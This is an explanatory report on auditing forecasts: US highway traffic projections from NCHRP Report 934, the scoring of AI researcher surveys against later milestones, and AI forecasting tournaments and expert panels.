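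Lawsuits like these also require someone who invested because of the forecast. The Clem7 group included only people who bought in the original offer and signed up with the company funding the case. When a ministry relies on an inflated forecast for an untolled road or a subsidised railway, taxpayers bear the loss, but there are no shareholders to sue.

Other forecasters didn't learn much from the Clem7 case either. Both sides had prepared extensive evidence about the forecasts, but they settled before a judge could test it, and all the settlement terms except the total are confidential.

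## US highways: rebuilding a lost record of forecasts

Most American roads charge no toll, so no lender loses money when traffic falls short of the forecast. Sponsors of large transit lines had to archive their forecasts, but state highway departments seldom kept theirs. NCHRP therefore commissioned researchers to find out how accurate road forecasts had been. Its Report 934 (2020) gives the results and shows how much work an audit takes when the records are missing.

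### Finding the forecasts

The team gathered forecasts from Florida, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Ohio, Wisconsin and four European countries. They arrived as spreadsheets, databases, scanned reports and data from earlier studies. The largest contributor, known only as Agency E, had recorded nearly every forecast since the early 2000s. Its managers had also told staff to clean out their office, so the staff gave the researchers about two dozen boxes of paper. Kentucky sent many reports, but the team left them out because it couldn't tell whether or when those projects had opened.

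This produced a database of 2,611 projects, of which the team could analyse 1,291. The National Academies, which published the report, blame incomplete information for the loss of more than 1,000 projects, but the team later said the 1,320 excluded projects had not yet opened. That is probably true of most of them, since 1,301 came from Agency E, which kept good records. The excluded projects don't include the worst losses, which are forecasts that nobody kept and that therefore never reached the database.

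The team could not verify an opening date for 488 of the 1,291 projects. It assumed that repaving and other small jobs finished within a year of the planned date and that larger ones took up to two years longer. It used the first traffic count after the assumed finish and adjusted the forecast to the year of that count. For example, if planners had forecast 10,000 vehicles a day for 2010 and 14,000 for 2030, the team would compare a 2012 count with 10,400.

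Other gaps were harder to fill. The type of project was unknown for 364 projects and the forecasting method for 676, so any comparison of methods leaves out more than half of the sample. The projects left out are not a random subset, because 562 of the 676 came from Agency E.

Some of the data were also wrong. The team checked by hand all 399 road segments where traffic had missed the forecast by more than 75%, and all but 18 looked like data errors. For one motorway ramp, the forecast was 10,780 vehicles a day and the recorded count was 129,013. A bug in the team's software had attached some counts to the wrong segments. Because the team checked only large misses, wrong counts that fell near the forecast stayed in the data, so the cleaning may have made the forecasts look slightly better than they were.

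The sample isn't random either. Older records survive mainly for big projects. Almost half of the forecasts in the sample are for repaving, and most of those are recent. About 90% of the projects opened in 2003 or later.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Traffic was 5.6% below forecast on average. The average error, ignoring sign, was 17.3%, and 90% of outcomes fell between 38% below the forecast and 37% above it. Traffic counts are also inexact, and 46.5% of the forecasts were off by less than the error engineers expect in a count.

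These figures treat each project as one observation. If each road segment counts separately, average traffic is 0.65% above forecast and the average error rises to 24.7%. Projects with many segments then carry more weight, and errors on different parts of a project no longer cancel out. Two auditors using the same data could therefore disagree about the direction of the bias.

Newer forecasts were more accurate:

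| Forecast made | Projects | Average percent difference from forecast | Average size, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1980 | 94 | +11 | 31 |
| 1981–1990 | 45 | +28 | 35 |
| 1991–2000 | 51 | +11 | 23 |
| 2001–2010 | 924 | −10 | 16 |
| After 2010 | 177 | −5 | 12 |

Better data and models may explain some of the improvement, but newer projects are also more routine. And the last row contains only short-range forecasts, because a forecast from 2012 could enter the sample only if the road had opened by 2017. Short-range forecasts are easier: the average error was 13% for forecasts made one year ahead and 17% for those made five years ahead, but 30% for those made more than five years ahead. Forecasts made in the opening year itself were an exception, with an average error of 20%. The team had no explanation for this, though wrong dates in the records could be the cause.

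Forecasts from computer models of regional travel were off by 16.9% on average, compared with 22.2% for trend lines, which extend past traffic counts. Forecasts that combined the two using the forecaster's judgement were off by 17.8%, so adding the trend line to the model did not help. However, the team had assumed that old Minnesota forecasts with no recorded method were trend lines. Old forecasts were less accurate in general, so this assumption may make trend lines look worse than they are. Trend lines also had almost no bias, while traffic averaged 8.4% below the models' forecasts.

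A fairer test would apply both methods to the same projects. According to NCHRP, American hurricane forecasters already run experimental methods on the same data as the official ones and promote those that prove more accurate.

### Removing the Great Recession

Earlier studies had mostly found more traffic on untolled roads than planners forecast, including the 9.5% in Flyvbjerg's sample. The team suspected that the recession of 2008–09 had reversed the sign, and estimated what the errors would have been without it:

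1. Measure how strongly unemployment affects traffic. In this database, each extra percentage point of unemployment in the opening year went with about 3% less traffic, other things being equal.
2. For each project that opened from 2008 to 2014, subtract the county's unemployment rate in 2007 from its rate in the opening year.
3. Raise the traffic count by 3% for each point of difference.
4. Leave the forecast unchanged and recalculate the error.

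Suppose planners forecast 10,000 vehicles a day and the actual count was 9,200, in a county where unemployment had risen from 5% to 9%. Adjusting the count upward by 3% for each of the four percentage points adds 12%, which brings it to about 10,300. The percent difference from the forecast changes from −8% to +3%.

The adjustment changed the average from −8.2% to +1.9% for projects that opened from 2008 to 2014, and from −5.6% to +1.3% for the whole sample. The spread grew slightly, so the recession explains why so many forecasts missed in the same direction but not why some missed by far more than others.

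The team concluded that the recession was the main reason traffic fell short of forecasts on average. The recession may well explain the shortfall on roads that opened during it, but traffic on the 351 projects that opened from 2003 to 2008 was already 8% below forecast on average, and most of those years came before unemployment soared. The forecasts may also have missed a change in driving per person, which had grown for decades and then levelled off in the early 2000s. The adjusted average is near zero partly because old roads with more traffic than forecast offset newer ones with less.

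Forecasters also seem to have assumed that the economy would stay as it was. The National Academies report that each extra percentage point of unemployment in the year forecasters made their prediction was associated with about 1% more traffic than expected later. This resembles the assumption drag in Danish road forecasts, where planners mistook a temporary slump for a lasting one.

### How many independent observations are there?

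With 1,291 projects, the average error looks very precise. The errors have a standard deviation of 24.8 percentage points. If they were independent, the uncertainty of their average (its standard error) would be

24.8 / √1,291 = 0.7 percentage points

A bias of 5.6 points is eight times that, so chance could hardly explain it. But the errors are not independent, because one recession lowered traffic on hundreds of these roads at once. If any two errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, then *n* outcomes tell us as much about the average as this many independent ones:

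*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Nobody has published *ρ* for these roads, but even a small value matters. With *ρ* at 0.05, the 1,291 projects carry about as much information as 20 independent observations, and the standard error rises to 5.6 points, the same size as the bias. Shared shocks that typically move all the errors by 5 or 6 points would produce that correlation, and the recession adjustment moved the affected projects by 10 points.

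Adding more roads from the same years hardly helps, because at that correlation even a million projects would give no more information than 20 independent ones. To learn whether forecasters are biased in general, an auditor needs forecasts from other decades with other shocks. Shared shocks distort comparisons within one period less, since a recession lowers traffic on both motorways and local roads.

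NCHRP recognises a smaller version of this problem. Forecasts for segments of the same road tend to miss in the same direction, so treating them as separate observations can make a chance result look significant. The team reported its main averages by project for this reason, but it still fitted its statistical models to individual segments, so the results of those models look more certain than they are.

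### Would a better forecast have changed the road?

Highway engineers have an old saying that a traffic forecast only needs to be accurate to within half a lane. The team tested this by calculating how many lanes each segment needed for the forecast traffic and for the actual traffic.

If an urban freeway is forecast to carry 100,000 vehicles a day, the team's standard values put 9.7% of them in the busiest hour and 55.8% of those in the busier direction, or about 5,400 vehicles. Dividing by 0.92 allows for uneven flow within the hour. One lane carries at most 2,400 vehicles an hour, so this direction needs 2.45 lanes, which rounds up to three. If actual traffic is 83,000 vehicles a day, 17% below the forecast, it still needs three lanes. At 80,000, 20% below the forecast, it needs only two, so the state has built one lane too many in each direction.

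Of the 3,912 segments, 37 (about 1%) needed an extra lane for the actual traffic. Another 158 (4%) could have had fewer lanes, including 92 on interstate highways. The forecasts were therefore good enough for choosing the number of lanes about 95% of the time, even though the average error on individual segments was 24.7%.

This result is probably too favourable. Many of the projects were repaving jobs, which involved no decision about how many lanes to build. The team also assumed that every lane could run at maximum capacity. Engineers who want traffic to flow freely plan for fewer vehicles per lane, so a smaller forecast error is enough to change the number of lanes. The test also didn't assess whether a road was worth building.

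Forecasts might run high partly because adding a lane later costs more than building it at the start, so a cautious engineer may prefer too much road to too little.

### Studying a few projects in detail

The team also examined six projects closely to find out why their forecasts had missed. For five of them, it could replace wrong assumptions about matters such as population, jobs and fuel prices with the actual figures:

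| Project | Percent difference from forecast | After correcting the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Eastown Road Extension, Ohio | −43 | −28 |
| Indian Street Bridge, Florida | −60 | −56 |
| Central Artery Tunnel, Boston | −16 | −10 |
| Cynthiana Bypass, Kentucky | −27 | −8 |
| US-41, Wisconsin | −5 | −6 |

According to the table, these corrections removed most of the error only for Cynthiana, where forecasters had greatly overestimated traffic from outside the area. The National Academies say the corrections did so in four of the five cases. The report's text gives a remaining error of 3% for Eastown Road, which contradicts its table. Nobody knows why the Florida bridge carried so little traffic.

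The sixth project, a private toll road in San Diego, opened in November 2007, just before the recession. Its operator went bankrupt in 2010. The team could not calculate from the surviving documents how much each cause contributed.

The detailed studies worked best where an agency had kept the original computer model. The team was able to run all three models it received, including some at least 15 years old, although colleagues had doubted that anyone could still run such old files.

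### Archiving forecasts and publishing ranges

The report recommends three levels of forecast archive. "Bronze" is for every forecast and records the project, the forecast, the method, the relevant dates and the later traffic count. "Silver", for large or novel projects, adds the assumptions and a plan for collecting data after the project opens. "Gold", for unique or innovative projects, adds the files needed to run the model again. The team also wants agencies to archive a sample of ordinary projects at the two higher levels, so that detailed studies don't cover only unusual ones.

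The basic records are so small that the team's whole database takes up less than 50 megabytes. It is public, unlike Flyvbjerg's, and its software logs every change and who made it.

The second recommendation is to publish a range with each forecast, using the errors of past forecasts. Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues (2021), who included Martin Wachs, the researcher who had interviewed planners about "cooked" forecasts, contrast this with the usual practice of guessing how far each input might be off. Their method is quantile regression. Ordinary regression draws a line through the middle of the data, while quantile regression can draw one with 5% of the outcomes below it. To find that line, the calculation penalises an outcome below it 19 times as heavily as one the same distance above. The simplest version in the report gives these limits:

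lower limit = 0.62 × forecast − 827

upper limit = 1.42 × forecast + 2,940

For a forecast of 10,000 vehicles a day, the range of about 5,400 to just over 17,000 should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. More detailed versions account for road type and how far ahead the forecast is made. In one example from NCHRP, a forecast of 15,000 for a wider local road becomes a range of 7,500 to 17,500. The report advises agencies to replace these national formulas with ones fitted to their own records.

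Such ranges show uncertainty that a single number leaves out, but they depend on future shocks resembling past ones. The share of outcomes that fall inside their ranges can also differ from nine in ten in any given year. An agency might see nearly all its outcomes fall inside their ranges for several years, then a large share fall outside in one recession.

### Which agencies do this?

Ohio and two Florida districts were keeping Bronze-level archives before the report came out. Wisconsin and one of those Florida districts also kept Silver-level records, and some sponsors of federally funded transit projects kept enough to reproduce their forecasts. These practices predate the report, so they aren't evidence that its advice had any effect. NCHRP knew of only one regular review of untolled road forecasts in North America or Europe, England's POPE programme.

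It is unclear how many agencies have since adopted the recommendations. The National Academies' *Incorporating Uncertainty into Long-Range Transportation Planning* (2026) warns that planners who ignore uncertainty may waste money on unnecessary or over-designed roads, but agencies may not follow its guidance. One practical test would be to score the 1,320 projects the team had to leave out, many of which have probably opened by now.

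## Surveys of AI researchers

Like old road forecasts, predictions about AI were scattered, so the first audit also began with a search. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 dated predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts disagreed considerably, and the most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed.

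Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistaken comparison between experts and non-experts to an error in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the main clue was that Armstrong and Sotala's public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The correction removes one piece of evidence that experts don't predict better than non-experts, but it doesn't show that they do.

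The comparison with failed predictions has a different weakness. Until human-level AI arrives, only predictions whose dates have passed can be scored, and all of them were too early, so any check will find that forecasters were too optimistic. Published predictions are probably also biased towards early dates. AI Impacts, a research project that Grace leads, points out that optimists are more likely to become experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

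### Asking a defined group the same questions

Since 2016 Grace has avoided the second problem by sending her survey to every researcher she can reach in a defined group. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the 2024 survey. The first two surveys went to researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. In 2023 she expanded the group to cover five conferences and a journal, wrote to about 20,000 people and heard from 15% of them.

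To avoid hearing mostly from people with strong opinions, AI Impacts pays respondents, sends many reminders and keeps the invitation vague, according to its *FAQ*. Some bias remains, since researchers who took their first degree in Asia answered less often than others and expected human-level AI sooner. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because many of them seemed to assume that AI threatens human existence, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

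The 2016 survey listed 32 narrow milestones, such as folding laundry as well as the best humans or writing a high school history essay. Researchers estimated when each would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Some gave the number of years until the chance of feasibility reached 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years.

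Asking researchers when AI will reach a milestone often produces a different forecast from asking how likely it is by a fixed date. In 2016 the median researcher expected an even chance of human-level AI within 40 years, but researchers asked for the probability within 40 years said 30%. A change of wording had a larger effect. When the survey asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the median answer was 2061. When it asked the same about every occupation, the median was 2138, according to Alexander in *Through a Glass Darkly*. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart still found a gap of 69 years, between 2047 and 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the earlier of those dates had moved by 13 years since the 2022 survey.

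To turn the answers into a curve of probability over time, analysts draw a curve through each person's points and then combine the curves, for example by averaging the probabilities for each year. Suppose one researcher gives a 10% chance by year 5, 50% by year 10 and 90% by year 20, and another gives the same chances for years 10, 30 and 60. The average chance by year 10 is 30%. If straight lines connect the points, the average reaches 50% in about year 17, although the researchers' own 50% dates average to year 20. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so two analysts can publish different dates from the same answers.

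### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked all 32 milestones in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey called a milestone "feasible" if a laboratory could reach it within a year, so Levermore scored the probabilities that researchers had given for five and a half years. The researchers had expected about nine milestones by February 2023, and Levermore judged that ten had happened.

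The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better). After readers objected, Levermore changed two rulings and the score rose to 0.21. To test whether the researchers had been too fast or too slow, Levermore also scored their answers with every waiting time stretched or shortened:

| Waiting time | First score | After the two changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 | 0.26 |
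| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| As stated | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The stated answers did best both times, so the researchers had the overall pace about right. They were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Giving each of the 32 milestones a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, but this baseline is hard to beat because it uses the fact that ten of them happened, which nobody knew in 2016. Levermore tried an easier baseline, shuffling the forecasts among the milestones at random, and got 0.31. That shuffle was unlucky, since the average over many would be about 0.27, but the real forecasts' 0.21 is better than that average too.

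Most of the penalty came from six milestones that had happened but that Levermore scored as 10% forecasts. They included transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. Levermore had rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the researchers had stated, and thought this was unfair to them. Interpolating linearly between their answers instead gives a score of 0.22, so the rounding made little difference.

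The score depends much more on the judge. One of the changed rulings concerned the computer game Starcraft, where AI had to beat the best human players. A program had beaten many professionals, but it had beaten a top champion only when the champion played under heavy restrictions. Levermore first counted this as meeting the milestone and later did not. That reversal left the score the same, because the researchers had given the milestone a 50% chance, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met. The whole change in the score came from the other milestone, explaining an AI's moves in a game. The researchers had given it a 10% chance, and Levermore decided that ChatGPT could do it after all.

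A single ruling on a 10% milestone therefore moves the score by 0.025. Levermore thought the true number of milestones reached could be from 7 to 15. If five more of the 10% milestones were counted as reached, the score would be 0.34, which is worse than answering 50% to everything.

Alexander graded the same survey with a panel of three judges, who counted the high school essay as done. Levermore had rejected it for lack of evidence that such an essay had earned high marks. Even a panel doesn't remove the problem, since Alexander's table for the 2016 survey lists speech transcription and making a new video from a different angle as done by 2022, while the table for the next survey lists both as not done.

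### Dates for things already done

The 2022 survey repeated the questions with the same wording, including some about milestones that AI had already reached. A program called Pluribus beat a champion of the World Series of Poker in 2019, but in 2022 the median researcher expected AI to play well enough to win that tournament in 2027. In 2021, AI learned to sort unfamiliar objects into classes and to write a standard sorting program, but the median forecast for both was 2025.

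Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so thought they had misunderstood the question. But they did no better on milestones that were still open. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suggests that people without a worked-out view choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable. Somebody who says "six years" about any moderately hard problem will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. Between those two surveys, the median milestone's predicted date became three years later, half the shift this explanation predicts. If Alexander is right, the 2016 answers were accurate partly by luck, because AI happened to reach the moderately hard milestones after about the number of years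 people tend to give.

This resembles assumption drag in road forecasts, where people keep using a figure after it is outdated. It is also a reason to score the same survey in several different years before trusting it.

### The famous mathematics problem

The next surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

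AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026, and by then the forecast had failed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and that AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, in July. At the end of August, OpenAI put about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Within 88 hours the agents had proved that the equations sometimes break down, which solved the Millennium Prize problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

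On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of a second Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day, volunteers had checked it with several independent programs, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified it as correct.

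The milestone arrived about 28 years before the median date. But whether "AI" solved these problems depends on how the question is worded. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the Navier–Stokes paper lists OpenAI as its author and acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the work together. A question on the forecasting website Metaculus (2024) is stricter, asking when an AI system "operating independently" will solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal.

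The Riemann proof probably fails both parts of that test for now. A mathematician worked on it, and Alpöge has released only a four-page note and the code because the written version runs to more than 250,000 pages. The Clay institute still lists the problem as unsolved because its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance, according to *"AI攻克黎曼猜想"获Lean数学社区认证* (2026) on the Chinese science news site 科学网. An auditor could therefore record the same proof as a success in 2026 or not until 2029 or later. The judge should choose between "AI can produce a correct proof" and "AI working alone has published one" before asking for forecasts.

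### Scoring timelines before they run out

Suppose forecasters give each of ten milestones an even chance of happening by 2030, and by 2027 two have happened. An audit in 2027 can find errors in only one direction, because the other eight milestones can't count as late until 2030. An auditor who scores only the two that have happened will conclude that the forecast dates were too late, although some milestones should arrive before 2030 even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

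The remedy is to score all ten milestones against the chance that the forecasters gave for 2027. If they gave each a 20% chance, they expected two to happen, and two did. Each of those two has a Brier score of 0.64, which looks terrible by itself. The eight that have not happened score 0.04 each, so the average over all ten is 0.16, which is what well-calibrated forecasts of 20% should score. If five had happened, the forecasts would probably have been too slow, because the chance of five or more would be only 3% if the milestones were independent.

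Levermore's audit worked this way, checking all 32 milestones at one date. Alexander used a different method to grade the 2022 survey in 2023, and found that nine milestones had come early and none late. No milestone could have been late by then, because the earliest median date in the survey was 2024.

A fairer test of the 2022 survey leaves out the three milestones that AI had already reached by 2021. If researchers had given each of the other 29 a 10% chance of being reached within a year, they would have expected about three. ChatGPT alone reached five, so the forecasts still look too slow. But those five came from the same product, so they are closer to one surprise than to five separate ones, just as one recession lowered traffic on hundreds of American roads.

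Researchers gave the mathematics milestone an even chance of arriving by 2054, but we can't infer from that what chance they gave it of arriving by 2026. If they thought the chance was equal in every year, 50% over 30 years comes to about 4.5% over the first two. Among 30 milestones with those odds, one or two should arrive that early, and people will write about the ones that do. The forecast was still a bad miss, as was Todd's own estimate of 7% by the end of 2027, which gets a penalty of 0.86. To show that AI researchers' forecasts in 2024 were generally too slow, an auditor would have to score every milestone in that survey, including the ones that nobody has reached.

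The AI Impacts surveys can be scored after the fact because they record several probabilities for each milestone, while many published predictions give only a year. Some of the 2016 respondents estimated the probability of reaching a milestone within ten years. Levermore had to leave those answers out in 2023, but the ten-year period ended in 2026, so an auditor can now score them without estimating probabilities between the stated dates.

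## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI

AI Impacts pays researchers the same amount whether or not their forecasts are accurate. Organisers of forecasting tournaments reward accuracy and write down in advance what will settle each question. This makes tournaments the closest thing AI forecasting has to a proper audit.

Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that tracks AI progress, collected 2,700 predictions on 100 questions between December 2018 and December 2019. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that the forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.146, better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Many of the questions were still open, so the score covers only those that closed early.

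### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes three stages: participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with people of their own type, then again in groups that mixed the two. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

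By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
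| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These probabilities are best read as the chance of a result at least as good as the actual one. A well-calibrated forecaster will give that a high probability on some questions and a low one on others, with an average near 50%. If the four results were independent, an average as low as the superforecasters' would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times, and one as low as the experts' about once in 25. But all four depended on the same improvement in language models. If they were perfectly correlated, they would amount to a single result, and the chances would be about one in ten for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts. So this is fairly good evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI, and weaker evidence that experts did.

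*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark in an earlier experiment, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023.

Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their smaller error on AI may therefore reflect enthusiasm for technology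 as much as knowledge of it.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That doesn't prove the groups are equally good, because 38 questions are too few to detect a modest difference. Suppose every event has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score will be better by only 0.01 on average, but luck typically moves the gap by about 0.09 on each question. It would take about 340 independent questions for the expected gap to be twice its standard error. Large differences can be detected with fewer questions. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

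Individual participants were also less accurate than two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat "no change", but they did not beat "the trend continues".

Many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and forecasting more of the same is hard to beat on those. But "no change" would have done terribly on MATH, so to judge the AI forecasts, an auditor would have to compare them with the two rules on the AI questions alone.

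The next batch of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The institute will also check again whether people who forecast short-term events accurately hold different views about long-term risks. It found no relationship on the first 38 questions.

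### A standing panel of experts

A tournament held once can't show how people change their minds, so in June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the source of the forecasts of artificial general intelligence for 2050 and 2047. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel began with 339 experts, of whom 119 work on policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

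Each survey has five or six questions, and the institute plans to run one every month for at least three years. That would produce about 200 questions, many with several dates, so the panel's data could eventually reveal differences that the tournament's data could not.

The researchers recruited from lists of people policymakers would be likely to consult. Only about 7% of the 4,013 people on the lists took part, though others joined on a colleague's recommendation. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of the target group and 28% of the first respondents. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of respondents. The researchers weight the answers to correct for this, which hardly changes the results.

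Experts who answer every survey earn $2,000 a year, and there are prizes for accuracy, measured by scoring rules similar to Brier's. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

Panellists usually give three numbers for each quantity they forecast: a median, a low figure that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. For the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, the typical expert answers were a median of 18%, a low figure of 9% and a high figure of 28%. If a panellist is well calibrated, about half of outcomes should fall between their low and high figures.

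Some questions have no outside measure, so the panel's own later opinion will settle them. Answers to these questions are easy to misread. One question asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had best matched a "rapid" scenario. The average expert answered 23%, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It changed the wording after readers objected. If 40% of the panel chooses "rapid" in 2030, the forecast will have been 17 points too low, but someone scoring it as a 23% chance might record only that rapid progress did not happen.

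### First outcomes

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts with events in October 2026. The table combines Todd's figures with the institute's.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026 (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
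| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially helps to | 20% chance by 2030 (median expert) | Proofs of two problems in 2026, not yet formally accepted |

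The clearest miss was on FrontierMath. When the panel first answered, the best AI system solved 19% of the problems, and only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030. AI reached 90% little more than a year later. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he still forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and AI passed that score by the end of 2025.

An average of the experts' forecasts on the Millennium question would hide wide disagreement. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 10% or less by 2030, and another quarter gave 50% or more. If the institute accepts the 2026 proofs, the Brier penalty will be at least 0.81 for the first group and at most 0.25 for the second.

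The programming result deserves less weight. The 33% came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solving five of 15 problems, a set so small that each correct answer adds almost seven percentage points. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but three different problems between them. GPT-5.2's total was therefore only two more than the number AI systems could already solve. Todd gives a higher best score for the end of 2025, 53%.

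The panel's forecast for the time horizon went out of date while people were still answering. The survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, with a starting figure of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone who answered in the last three days could have looked this up. An auditor should record when each person answered, as well as when the survey closed.

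The forecast for work done with AI's help may have been too low partly because the starting figure was too low. Panellists saw a figure of 2% for late 2024, taken from an early version of a research paper, which a later version revised to about 4.1%. Starting from 2%, a forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 meant that use would double. If the 5.7% is measured in the same way as the revised figure, use actually grew by about 39%, so the forecast underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth.

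The panel has also forecast when AI will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with those the Forecasting Research Institute collected from superforecasters in 2024. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster said by 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2033. By July, several AI systems were statistically tied with the superforecasters, and one ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

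Whether that makes the forecasts too slow depends on how the AI systems are compared with the superforecasters. The two groups answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. It warns that this adjustment gets less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where AI has an advantage in handling data, and that if enough systems enter, one will eventually win by luck. These objections are sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts.

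### What the panel changed, and what it has yet to score

In April 2026, the institute repeated one of its first questions, which asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies. Level 7 is comparable to credit cards, level 8 to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their answer by less than one level.

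Superforecasters had expected slightly less AI progress than experts in 2025, but they have since given earlier dates than experts on some questions. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts said 2030. The 2022 tournament, in which experts gave the more aggressive AI forecasts, was therefore not a reliable guide to which group would give the earlier date on this question.

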